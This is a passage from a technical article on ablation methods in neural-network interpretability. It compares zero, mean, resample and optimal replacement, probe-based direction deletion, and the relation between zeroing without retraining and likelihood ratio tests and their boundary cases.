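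This covers zero, mean and resample replacement. It doesn't cover counterfactual replacement, which copies the component's output from an edited version of the same prompt, such as one with different names. The copied output can still contain useful information about the original prompt.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the network treat one input as another or respond in a way that it never did in training. Suppose a classifier has two equally common inputs with different labels, and only one component distinguishes them. If a researcher deletes that information, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead copies in the component's output from the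 other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

Spoofing is a more precise objection to zeroing than the common one that it produces unusual activations. As Li and Janson point out, the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly every replacement creates a combination that would never occur normally. Such a combination is harmless if the later layers treat it like a normal one, and even an ordinary value can do harm if it belongs to a different input.

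The mean is the best constant, $a^*$, if the loss is the squared error and the network's output depends linearly on the component, with coefficients unrelated to the component's value. Later layers are usually far from linear, and then the mean can be a poor choice, as in the $u^2$ example.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2, using the name task with Mary and John. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean replacement. Replacing zero with a better constant therefore removed about 89% of the median component's apparent importance under zeroing.

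Li and Janson attribute this whole excess to spoofing, since the best constant carries no more information about the input than zero does. But their definition also counts the loss of any useful constant, like the 2 in the first example, as spoofing. A researcher testing the dependence claim may want to count that loss, but it is irrelevant to the information claim.

Even the constant chosen by optimal ablation can send later layers a false signal, because a component that normally gives strong, exact information may have no neutral value. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the constant might activate a mechanism that the network didn't previously use for the task. They think a network is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms, because redundancy wastes capacity. But other researchers found backup heads in GPT-2 on this same task, which weakens that argument.

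### How much the choice changes the verdict

The replacement value can decide the outcome of an experiment. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined several published circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The original test of GPT-2's circuit for the name task used mean replacement, and the circuit kept 87% of the difference between the logits for the right and the wrong name. The score was systematically lower when Miller and colleagues resampled the heads outside the circuit instead. Other changes to the procedure, such as replacing individual connections rather than whole heads, pushed the typical score well above 100%.

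Another of their cases shows spoofing. The model Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options. Replacing its activations with averages only deleted the information about the sport, so the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport supported a wrong answer, and the model was never right.

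Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler rather than from training, so its algorithm was known exactly. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection appears necessary when it is zeroed, because zeroing destroys this information, but it appears unnecessary under resampling, which puts identical information back.

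Both results are correct, but for different tasks. The network needs the connection if the task includes working out the position, but not if the position is part of the background. Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly determines which task the researcher is testing. Mismatched replacement values had already skewed an evaluation of three automatic methods for finding circuits. The evaluators had defined the correct circuit by zeroing, but the methods searched by resampling, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and made every method test individual connections, all three found the correct circuit perfectly.

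The choice can also change which circuit looks best. Li and Janson compared the hand-built circuit for the name task with circuits from an automatic search. Under mean, resample and counterfactual replacement, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% below that of the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. They infer that the other methods exaggerated the faults of the hand-built circuit. This inference assumes that the people who built the circuit found the important parts.

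More recent experiments show that some results change little when the replacement value changes. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for GPT-2's backup heads, replacing each removed head's output with zero, its mean, an output drawn at random from another prompt or position, or random noise with the same mean and spread. Their method, which compares two removals of each head, ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head between 94.1% and 97.4% of the time, depending on the replacement. When they ranked heads by removing each one alone, as in an ordinary zeroing experiment, the figure was lower and varied more, from 60.3% to 75.3%.

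*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar agreement between zeroing and mean replacement for the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most on a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with mean replacement. On plain arithmetic, it fell by 60.2% and 55.4%. The differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between random samples of the questions.

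The agreement may not extend to other heads, because these five were selected for their large effects. When removing a head does little damage, disturbance can more easily account for most of the drop, as it typically does in Li and Janson's results. An easy way to check is to run the experiment with at least two replacement values. If zeroing causes a large drop and the best constant causes almost none, the network depends on the component's typical output level or is disrupted by the zero value, but it doesn't need the component's information about each input.

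### Zeroing as a deliberately harsh test

*Thinking Sparks!* looked for attention heads that become active when a model is trained to reason through problems step by step. It defends zeroing as an "intentionally aggressive removal test", partly for a practical reason. A useful average has to come from comparable inputs, but open-ended mathematics problems differ in length, content and stage of reasoning, so it is hard to say what a head's average output should be at a given point.

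In a pilot experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers applied mean replacement to two groups of five heads. One group had become active during reasoning training, and the other was active only in the original model. Both replacements lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. The researchers decided that mean replacement didn't distinguish the groups well enough, so they chose zeroing. In the main experiment, zeroing reasoning heads lowered the score on these problems from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing heads from the original model lowered it to 53.0.

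The fact that zeroing separates the groups is a poor reason to prefer it. The groups might be equally important, and the difference might reflect how much zeros from each group disrupt the later layers. When the researchers used general-knowledge questions to find a third group of heads in the same model and then zeroed it, the score fell to zero on all four benchmarks. The network might need those heads for every kind of problem, or the zeros might have disrupted it so badly that it could no longer produce usable answers. In a larger version of the model, zeroing the corresponding group lowered two scores slightly and raised the other two.

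The defence works better for a narrower claim. *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large drop "only as evidence of necessity under complete removal" and leaves optimal and counterfactual replacement to future work. Zeroing shows what happens when a group of heads is switched off, which an engineer wants to know before deleting them to save computing time. In that case any disturbance is a real drawback of deleting them, unless the engineer plans to adjust the rest of the network afterwards.

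Zero can also be a normal input for the later layers. Dropout is a training method that zeroes randomly chosen units at each step, so the network learns to work without them. Li and Janson note that zeroing accurately measures the effect of deletion in such a network. But dropout also encourages the network to spread the same work over many components, which makes each one less important. Retraining an existing network with dropout would therefore change the network being studied.

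### When the information survives

When the component is a direction in a layer's activations, researchers often find it by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of the activations. The weights give a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1. To zero it, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation vector $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

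If $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Researchers commonly take a large drop in performance as evidence that the network depends on the quantity, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the quantity is no longer in the layer.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption by training a new probe on the altered activations. If the quantity were gone, the new probe should do no better than chance. Jiang ran the check on small networks of five designs: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a design that updates a running state as it reads a sequence) and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Each had four layers with 128 channels. There were three tasks, and at each position in a sequence the network had to report one of the following:

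- whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (the parity task);
- the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects (the permutation task);
- the number of brackets currently open (the bracket task).

The new probe recovered almost all of the original accuracy. On the bracket task, probe accuracy in the transformer's first layer was 1.000 before and after the deletion. On the parity task, probe accuracy in Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. The new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks, which came from four training runs for each design and task. A probe that chooses among several answers uses more than one direction, but when Jiang deleted all the directions that the first probe used, accuracy still recovered with a new probe.

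For example, suppose a layer stores a quantity $y$, either 0 or 1, twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first coordinate. Zeroing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. The network fails if its later layers use the first coordinate, but if they use the second, it works perfectly even if it depends entirely on $y$. Neither result shows whether the network needs $y$, because the second coordinate still holds it.

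Jiang's networks showed both patterns. To compare tasks with different rates of guessing, Jiang measured the relative drop:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}.$$

A value of 1 means the network is guessing. Deleting one direction reduced performance on the bracket task by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the number of open brackets. On the parity and permutation tasks, the relative drops were between 0 and 4.9%, so an ordinary experiment would have suggested the networks didn't need the quantity. One appendix gives much larger single-direction drops on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and Jiang doesn't explain the discrepancy.

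The refit check requires training one extra probe, and researchers could use it for other components. For instance, after zeroing an attention head, they could train a probe on the residual stream to see whether another component has supplied the same information.

### Removing every readable direction

If one deletion leaves the quantity readable, the researcher can keep deleting. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a procedure for this in 2020, called iterative nullspace projection, and Elazar and colleagues used it the following year to test what language models rely on. Jiang applied it as follows:

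1. Train a linear probe to predict the quantity from the layer's activations.
2. Delete the probe's direction from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and delete its direction as well.
4. Repeat until no new probe beats chance, or until the number of deleted directions reaches a limit. The limit was 100 for the small networks.
5. Run the network with all of these directions deleted at once, and measure the drop in performance.
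6. Delete the same number of random directions instead, to see how much damage a deletion of that size does by itself.

On the parity and permutation tasks, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Deleting random directions cost at most 0.039. These are the averages for parity, where guessing gives a probe an accuracy of 0.5:

| Design | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Relative drop | Drop from random directions |
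|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |

In most of these cases there was little doubt beforehand that the network needed the quantity, because the probe's target was the answer the network had to output, and Jiang usually deleted it from the last layer, just before the output. The large drops are therefore unsurprising, but they make the experiment a good check on single-direction deletion, which caused almost no drop even though the network certainly needed the information.

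The LSTM result shows that a large drop can still be hard to interpret. After 100 deletions, a new probe could still read parity with 0.859 accuracy, even though the network was performing almost at chance. As in the two-coordinate example, the deletion had destroyed the form of the information the network used and left another form intact. In seven of the ten combinations, at least one training run reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. By the standard of the refit check, those drops show that the networks needed the deleted directions, but not that the quantity had been removed.

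One of the four Mamba networks trained on parity gave the opposite result. After 23 deletions, a new probe had an accuracy of 0.514, close to chance, but the network solved the task as well as before. The probe was on the last layer, with only the output stage after it, so the answer must still have been present there in a form that the linear probe couldn't read.

Linear probes can miss information that depends on combinations of activations. For example, suppose $y$ is 1 or −1, one coordinate is $y$ times a random sign, and another is the sign itself. No weighted sum of the two coordinates reveals $y$, but their product equals $y$. Before any deletion, Jiang also trained small nonlinear probes, which did at most 0.75 percentage points better than linear ones at the most important layers. That suggests the linear probes missed little at that stage, but nonlinear traces could remain after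 the deletions. Ravfogel and colleagues found in 2022 that blocking one kind of nonlinear probe doesn't reliably block another, so researchers have no general way to remove every trace of a quantity.

The number of deletions is a further problem on the bracket task. Every design reached the limit of 100 directions out of 128, and deleting 100 random directions also caused relative drops of 0.31 to 0.64. Jiang therefore compared the designs at 32 deletions. The transformer and the two Mamba designs had relative drops between 0.56 and 0.83, compared with less than 0.04 for random directions. For LSTM and GRU, deleting random directions caused drops of 0.28 and 0.14, so the evidence for those two designs is weaker.

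### Larger pretrained networks

Jiang repeated the procedure on two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after training them further on the tasks. The limit was 256 directions out of 768. On parity, the relative drop was 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, while random directions caused drops of less than 0.03. On the bracket task, the drops were 0.92 for Pythia and 0.71 for Mamba, but random directions also caused drops of 0.42 and 0.10.

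Most of the deletions were incomplete, with only four of the 16 networks (two models on two tasks, with four training runs of each combination) reaching chance before the limit. Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the drop that complete removal would cause, since more deletion should do more damage. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 around Pythia's average of 0.71 on parity.

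Pretrained Mamba also shows how a measurement fault can produce a drop near zero. Deleting one direction on the parity task caused a drop of 0.02%. The direction came from a probe, and Jiang had rescaled each channel to the same spread before training it. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale gave extra weight to channels that barely vary. The direction therefore carried no more of the layer's variation than a random one. Deleting it hardly changed the activations, so the experiment could not show what the network needed.

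Choosing a layer by the probe's accuracy can also make a difference between layers look like a difference between networks when results are averaged. On the bracket task, several layers of the small networks tied for the best accuracy, and the layer chosen depended on the training run. In the small Mamba networks, the relative drop was 0.12 to 0.14 when the third layer was chosen and zero when the fourth was.

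Even without ties, the layer where a quantity is easiest to read may not be the one where deleting its direction does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, the probe for open brackets was most accurate in the last of 12 layers, at 98.8%, but deleting the direction in the eighth layer caused the largest drop in performance, about 30%. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate in the last of 24 layers, where deletion lowered performance by 0.67%, while deletion four layers earlier lowered it by 46%. A researcher who tests only the layer with the best probe could miss the layer where the network depends most on that direction.

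Deleting many directions also brings back the problem of the replacement value. The procedure sets the activations along the deleted directions to zero, which removes their average level together with the information. The random directions match the deleted ones in number, but they need not have similar averages or vary as much, so they don't fully account for this disturbance. Li and Janson describe a version of optimal ablation that would help. It keeps the rest of the layer unchanged and sets the part under test to the best constant instead of zero:

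$$h' = P_W h + a^*, \qquad a^* \in W^{\perp}.$$

Here $W$ is the part of the activation space that the researcher keeps, $P_W$ is the projection onto it, and $W^{\perp}$ is the deleted part. The constant is the same for every input, so it can't restore the deleted information. If the best constant brings performance back, the original drop came from setting those directions to zero. If performance stays low and a new probe trained on $h'$ can't recover the quantity, the evidence that the network needs the information is much stronger.

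## Zeroing without refitting is not a nested-model test

Zeroing a component leaves every other parameter at its trained value, whereas a likelihood ratio test requires refitting the smaller model. In the fertiliser example, refitting moved the intercept from 20.0 to 21.5. If the agronomist had instead set the slope to zero and left the intercept at 20.0 and the noise variance at 4.0, the predictions would have been 1.5 too low on average. Twice the drop in log-likelihood would have been 61 instead of 5.0.

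### The refitting inequality

Let $\beta$ stand for the component's parameters and $\eta$ for all the others, and let $(\hat\beta, \hat\eta)$ be the values that maximise the log-likelihood $\ell$. Zeroing the component gives a log-likelihood of $\ell(0,\hat\eta)$. Refitting searches over every possible value of $\eta$, including $\hat\eta$, so it can't do worse:

$$\ell(0,\hat\eta) \ \le\ \max_{\eta}\,\ell(0,\eta).$$

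Subtracting both sides from the log-likelihood of the full fit and doubling gives

$$2\big[\ell(\hat\beta,\hat\eta)-\ell(0,\hat\eta)\big] \ \ge\ 2\big[\ell(\hat\beta,\hat\eta)-\max_{\eta}\ell(0,\eta)\big].$$

The right side is the likelihood ratio statistic, and the left side is the corresponding figure from a zeroing experiment on the same data. At a maximum-likelihood fit, zeroing therefore overstates the loss unless the other parameters are already optimal for a model without the component. Self-repair doesn't change this, because a refitted network could use the same compensation.

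If the researcher refits only some of the other parameters, the result lies between those of no refitting and full refitting. Optimal ablation is a very limited refit of this kind, because choosing the best constant for an attention head's output amounts to refitting a constant term in that layer and leaving all the other weights unchanged.

### Two correlated predictors

A regression with two predictors shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a statistician has 1,000 observations of an outcome $y$ and two predictors, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each predictor has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation $r$ is 0.9. The noise is normal with a known variance of 1, so the maximum-likelihood fit is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Say that this fit is

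$$\hat y = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 .$$

The deviance is minus twice the log-likelihood. Here it equals the sum of squared errors plus a constant.

Zeroing the coefficient of $x_1$ adds $0.1x_1$ to each error. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the predictors, so the deviance rises by the sum of the squared added terms, 1,000 × 0.1² = 10.

To see what refitting does, split $x_1$ into a part that $x_2$ predicts and a remainder $\delta$ that is uncorrelated with $x_2$:

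$$x_1 = 0.9\,x_2 + \delta, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\delta) = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19 .$$

The original fit then equals $0.19\,x_2 + 0.1\,\delta$. A model without $x_1$ can reproduce the first term by raising the coefficient of $x_2$ from 0.10 to 0.19. It loses only $0.1\,\delta$, so the deviance rises by 1,000 × 0.1² × 0.19 = 1.9.

| Change to the model | Coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Rise in deviance | Chi-squared p-value |
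|---|---|---|---|
| Zero $x_1$, keep the rest | 0 and 0.10 | 10 | 0.002 (not valid) |
| Remove $x_1$ and refit | 0 and 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| Remove both predictors | 0 and 0 | 38 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The ratio between the first two results doesn't depend on the sample size or the coefficient:

$$\frac{n\hat\beta_1^2}{n\hat\beta_1^2(1-r^2)} = \frac{1}{1-r^2} \approx 5.3 .$$

A statistician who treats 10 as a chi-squared value would call $x_1$ highly significant, although the data are compatible with a true coefficient of zero. If the true coefficient were zero, the result of zeroing would be distributed as 5.3 times a chi-squared variable and would exceed the usual threshold of 3.84 about 39% of the time instead of 5%.

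Choosing a different replacement value doesn't help in this example, because both predictors have a mean of 0. Zero is already the best constant, so optimal ablation would also give 10.

### Components that were trained together

The coefficients depend on each other because the statistician estimated them together. Most of the signal in $x_1$ is also in $x_2$, and the fit divides it between them. Zeroing the coefficient of $x_1$ removes its whole contribution, including the part that $x_2$ could supply after refitting. Refitting without $x_1$ measures only what $x_1$ adds to $x_2$. Removing both predictors raises the deviance by 38, so the model needs at least one of them, even though it can do without either one alone.

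With more predictors, $r^2$ becomes the share of $x_1$'s variance that the other predictors together explain. That share may be very high inside a neural network, where the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value. If it were 99%, the ratio would be 100. The formula is exact only for linear models, but components that share a signal cause the same problem in any network.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves general versions of these results for linear regression. It also analyses a common method in which the researcher shuffles one predictor's values among the observations without refitting. On average, shuffling raises the sum of squared errors by twice as much as zeroing a predictor with mean 0, because it inserts wrong values instead of removing the right ones. In the example above, shuffling would give 20.

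Hooker and Mentch then simulated data with ten predictors, five of which had the same true coefficient. Two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. When they shuffled predictors in small neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three. Shuffling creates combinations of the two predictors that never occurred in training, such as a high value of one with a low value of the other, and the networks' predictions for such combinations were unreliable. Removing a predictor and refitting lowered the pair's ranking. They recommend removing correlated predictors together as well as one at a time.

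In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) measured the same kind of gap in deeper networks, which label each position in a long sequence. Some blocks of layers let these networks combine information from a wider stretch of the sequence at each position. Tian measured what these blocks contribute both by deleting them from a trained network and by training a new network without them. Deletion gave an estimate of their contribution 8.3 times as high as retraining did on simulated genomes, and 16.1 times as high on real data from the 1000 Genomes Project.

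The cause was normalisation, which rescales activations using their average and spread. These networks took the average over the whole sequence, so every position received a summary of all the others. Deleting the blocks also deleted their normalisation layers, which removed part of that information. A network trained without the blocks could still get the information from its remaining normalisation layers. When Tian calculated the averages separately at each position, deleting the blocks and retraining without them gave nearly the same result.

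### What varies in a zeroing experiment

A likelihood ratio test deals with uncertainty about a parameter. The agronomist doesn't know the true effect of fertiliser and has to estimate it from 100 plots, and another 100 plots would give a different estimate. A researcher who zeroes an attention head knows its weights exactly, so they don't need a test to find out whether the weights are zero. They are uncertain about the average effect of zeroing the head across inputs that weren't in the experiment.

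| | Likelihood ratio test | Zeroing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models fitted | Two | One, before the experiment |
| Null hypothesis | The parameter is zero in the process that produced the data | The average change in loss is zero |
| Source of chance variation | The data used to estimate the parameters | The inputs chosen for the test |

The natural analysis is a paired comparison. The researcher runs the intact and the zeroed network on the same $n$ inputs and records the difference in loss for each input:

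$$d_i = L_{\text{zeroed}}(x_i) - L_{\text{intact}}(x_i), \qquad t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} .$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With enough independent inputs, $t$ is approximately standard normal when the true average difference is zero. Pairing matters because some inputs are much harder than others for both networks, and subtracting one loss from the other removes much of that variation.

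In Huang's copying experiment, zeroing a head reduced the log-likelihood by an average of 0.412 nats over 100 examples. The relevant comparison is between this average and its standard error. If the per-example differences had a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error would be 0.1 and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.6. There is no reason to count the head's parameters as degrees of freedom, because twice the total reduction isn't a likelihood ratio statistic.

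Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, used a suitable design to look for heads whose removal improves performance. They tested every head of SmolLM3 on 2,000 arithmetic problems, then tried combinations of up to three of the ten best candidates. After fixing their choice, they ran the intact and zeroed models on 1,000 new problems. Zeroing raised accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%.

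The standard error of that gain depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The totals allow anything from 131 corrected answers and no new mistakes to 296 corrected answers and 165 new mistakes. The standard error is therefore between 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points, and the 13.1-point gain is well beyond chance either way. On a set of 500 programming problems, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 52.0%, a net gain of eight answers. Eight corrections and no new mistakes would be good evidence of improvement, but 44 corrections and 36 new mistakes could easily be chance. Researchers should therefore report the number of changes in each direction as well as the two accuracies.

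### Networks that are not maximum-likelihood fits

The refitting inequality applies to a model at its maximum-likelihood fit, but trained networks rarely reach that fit. Developers often stop training early, penalize large weights, or train on a mixture of tasks and then test on only one. The experiment may also use new data or measure accuracy instead of likelihood.

*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) argues that removing a variable that a model uses, without refitting, always increases the loss, even if the variable is irrelevant to the outcome. It therefore recommends refitting as the only guaranteed way to recognise irrelevant variables. But the loss need not increase for a network that isn't at its best fit for the task. In all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks, Nguyen and colleagues found heads whose removal raised accuracy, by 1.3 to 13.1 points.

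They also showed how such heads can arise even when training succeeds. In their simplified model, a signal $U$, equal to 1 or −1, appears in two equally common tasks. The right answer includes $aU$ in one task and ignores $U$ in the other. The model must use the same coefficient for $U$ in both tasks. A coefficient of $a/2$ gives the lowest average squared error, though it isn't the best for either task alone. With $a = 2$, the coefficient is 1 and $U$ contributes an error of 1 to each task. Removing the head that carries $U$ lowers the error to 0 on the task that ignores $U$ and raises it to 4 on the other.

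If the original network isn't at its best fit, retraining only the smaller network creates another problem. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation from four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation used in the rescaling with a fixed average and trained the models further, so the two versions aren't strictly nested, but the comparison raises the same issue. These were the losses on held-out text from the collection they used for the extra training:

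| Model | Original | Trained further, normalisation kept | Trained further, normalisation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

When models with and without normalisation both get the extra training, removing normalisation raises the loss by 0.067 nats for the small model and 0.025 for the largest. Removal seems to help when the retrained models without normalisation are compared with the originals, because the extra training lowers the loss by more than removal raises it. A likelihood ratio test avoids this problem because it compares two models fitted to the same data.

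### Recovery after retraining

In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) combined zeroing with limited retraining. They added a module modelled on the cerebellum to a recurrent network, which updates its internal state as it reads a sequence. The module sends a correction to the recurrent units at every step. The networks read sequences of 0s and 1s and learned two tasks: deciding whether the last digit matched the one $N - 1$ steps earlier, and deciding whether the last $N$ digits contained an odd number of 1s. Whenever accuracy passed 98%, the researchers raised $N$ by one.

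Silencing the module after training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 on the matching task and 0.45 on the parity task, where it left the networks close to chance. Voce and colleagues then retrained the readout, the final layer that turns the network's state into an answer. Accuracy on the matching task partly recovered at larger $N$ but stayed well below that of the intact network, and accuracy on the parity task hardly recovered. They concluded that the networks depended on the module.

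The retraining rules out the possibility that the network's state still contained the information and the old readout failed to use it. But the recurrent weights kept the values they had learned while the module was working. In terms of the inequality, this is a partial refit, and a full refit could have recovered more.

The same study includes networks trained without the module. They reached an average of $N = 31.0$ on the matching task and 16.3 on the parity task, compared with 34.7 and 19.0 for networks with the module. Those without it needed about twice as much training to reach half the highest level. The module made learning faster and somewhat more successful, but networks could learn both tasks without it. The comparison isn't exactly between nested models, because Voce and colleagues gave the networks without the module more recurrent units to equalise the number of parameters.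 Each average also comes from only three training runs.

Earlier studies that retrained more of the network found much more recovery. Meyes and colleagues in 2019 also studied VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of trained weights. They removed a quarter of the filters (units that detect a pattern anywhere in an image) from one of the two layers where removal did the most damage, then retrained the network with the earlier layers frozen. After one pass through the training data, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) was within one percentage point of the original, even though the initial damage had varied by up to 30 points. When they alternated removal and retraining until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, accuracy was still within four points of the original.

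In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to find names in text, then removed the half of its neurons that responded most strongly to place names. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes of retraining, it was 0.915. A researcher who stopped after zeroing would have seen an almost total loss of ability without learning that most of it was easy to restore.

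### When retraining fails

If performance doesn't recover after retraining, the component may be irreplaceable, or the retraining may have failed to find a good solution. The inequality requires the smaller model's best possible fit, which gradient descent may not find. If it doesn't, the measured loss will be too large.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, first replaced all the layer normalisation in GPT-2 Small at once. The loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined, and further training didn't repair the model. When Heimersheim removed the normalisation layers one at a time, with some training after each removal, the final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same training but kept its normalisation. Anyone who tried only the abrupt method would have concluded that GPT-2 can't work without normalisation.

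The layers don't have to be removed one by one either. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a method that fades out all the internal normalisation layers together while training continues, and keeps only the final one. This method reached losses similar to the one-by-one method's.

The same doubt applies to *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026). Chen, Yin and colleagues sorted the weights of three image classifiers by size and divided them into ten equal bands. They zeroed one band at a time and retrained the network for 20 passes through the data, using a mask to keep the removed weights at zero. The networks recovered from the loss of any band except the one with the largest weights. Without that band, two of the classifiers stayed near chance, at about 10% accuracy, on a set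 of images with ten categories.

The number of missing weights can't explain the failure, because removing any other tenth of the weights did no lasting harm. Chen, Yin and colleagues traced most of the failure to a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights. They acknowledge that removing the largest weights may take away much of the network's capacity, and they don't report how much results varied between runs. Accuracy near chance could also mean that retraining made no progress because the network was so badly damaged. Training the same reduced network from new random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

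### Whether the retrained network still answers the question

Researchers who want to know how a particular network works can object to retraining because the retrained network may solve the task by a new mechanism. Its success would then not show what the original network did. Lo and colleagues found evidence of such a change. Place names mainly activated neurons in the later layers of the original model, but after retraining they strongly activated neurons in earlier layers. In the regression example, refitting likewise changes the coefficient of $x_2$ from 0.10 to 0.19.

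The objection is correct for the dependence claim, which is about the trained network as it stands. Recovery after retraining doesn't refute that claim, and DistilBERT did depend on the neurons that Lo and colleagues removed. But the objection also means that a zeroing experiment can't be interpreted like a likelihood ratio test, which evaluates whether a model without the parameter could describe the data about as well when its remaining parameters can take different values. A researcher who rules out retraining because it changes the network can't also present the zeroing result as evidence for the design claim.

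Work on the importance of input variables already separates the two questions. Li and Janson distinguish a variable's importance to the best possible predictor from its importance within one particular model. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring importance, separates methods that fit a model twice, with and without a variable, from methods that alter the inputs of a single fitted model. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) uses "ablation study" only for retraining without a feature, whereas researchers who study the inside of networks usually use "ablation" for removal without retraining. Tian avoids the confusion by calling removal without retraining "ablation" and the other procedure "retraining".

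## When zero is the edge of the permitted range

Even when an analyst refits both models, Wilks' theorem fails if the true parameter value lies on the edge of its permitted range. With one tested parameter on the edge and all the others inside their ranges, the correct 5% cutoff is 2.71 instead of 3.84. With more parameters on the edge, the cutoff depends on how their estimates are correlated, and the usual cutoffs can be too high or too low.

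### Recognising a boundary

Zero is a boundary if the model permits values on only one side of it. Common examples are:

- a variance, such as the variance of accuracy between training runs, which is zero if every run would reach the same accuracy;
- a mixture weight, which is the share of observations that come from a second population;
- a coefficient that the analyst bars from being negative, such as the expected number of particles from a source.

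Mixture weights usually bring a second difficulty, because the mean of the second population is meaningless when that population's share is zero. Brazzale and Mameli treat mixtures separately for this reason. Ekvall, Hössjer and colleagues (2026) derive the distribution when both difficulties occur, in *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information*.

An ordinary weight can be positive or negative, so zero is inside its range. Penalising large weights during training pulls them towards zero but still allows either sign. A hidden unit that never outputs a negative number can also have an outgoing weight of either sign. The boundary results below therefore don't apply to most weights that researchers set to zero.

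The choice of parameters can hide a boundary or create a false one. The likelihood ratio statistic depends only on the highest likelihood each model can reach, so rewriting a model with different parameters doesn't change the statistic if the model still contains the same distributions. For example, an analyst could write a variance as $\tau^2$ and let $\tau$ take any value. Zero is now in the middle of the range of $\tau$, but $\tau$ and $-\tau$ give the same distribution, so the variance can still only increase from zero. The statistic has the same distribution as before, but Wilks' theorem now fails because the Fisher information about $\tau$ is zero at $\tau = 0$.

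### A gate on a component

A gate shows the opposite problem. Suppose a component's output $h$ passes through a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 and then through an output weight $v$:

$$y = a + g\,v\,h + \text{noise}.$$

Setting $g = 0$, the lowest value the gate can take, removes the component. The predictions depend on $g$ and $v$ only through their product, $w = gv$, which can have either sign if $v$ can. For instance, $w = -0.3$ could come from $g = 1$ and $v = -0.3$, or from $g = 0.5$ and $v = -0.6$. The larger model is therefore an ordinary regression with an unrestricted coefficient $w$, and zero is not a boundary for $w$. If $h$ is fixed, the statistic has the usual chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. An analyst who mistook the gate's lower limit for a boundary on $w$ and used 2.71 as the critical value would reject 10% of true null hypotheses instead of 5%.

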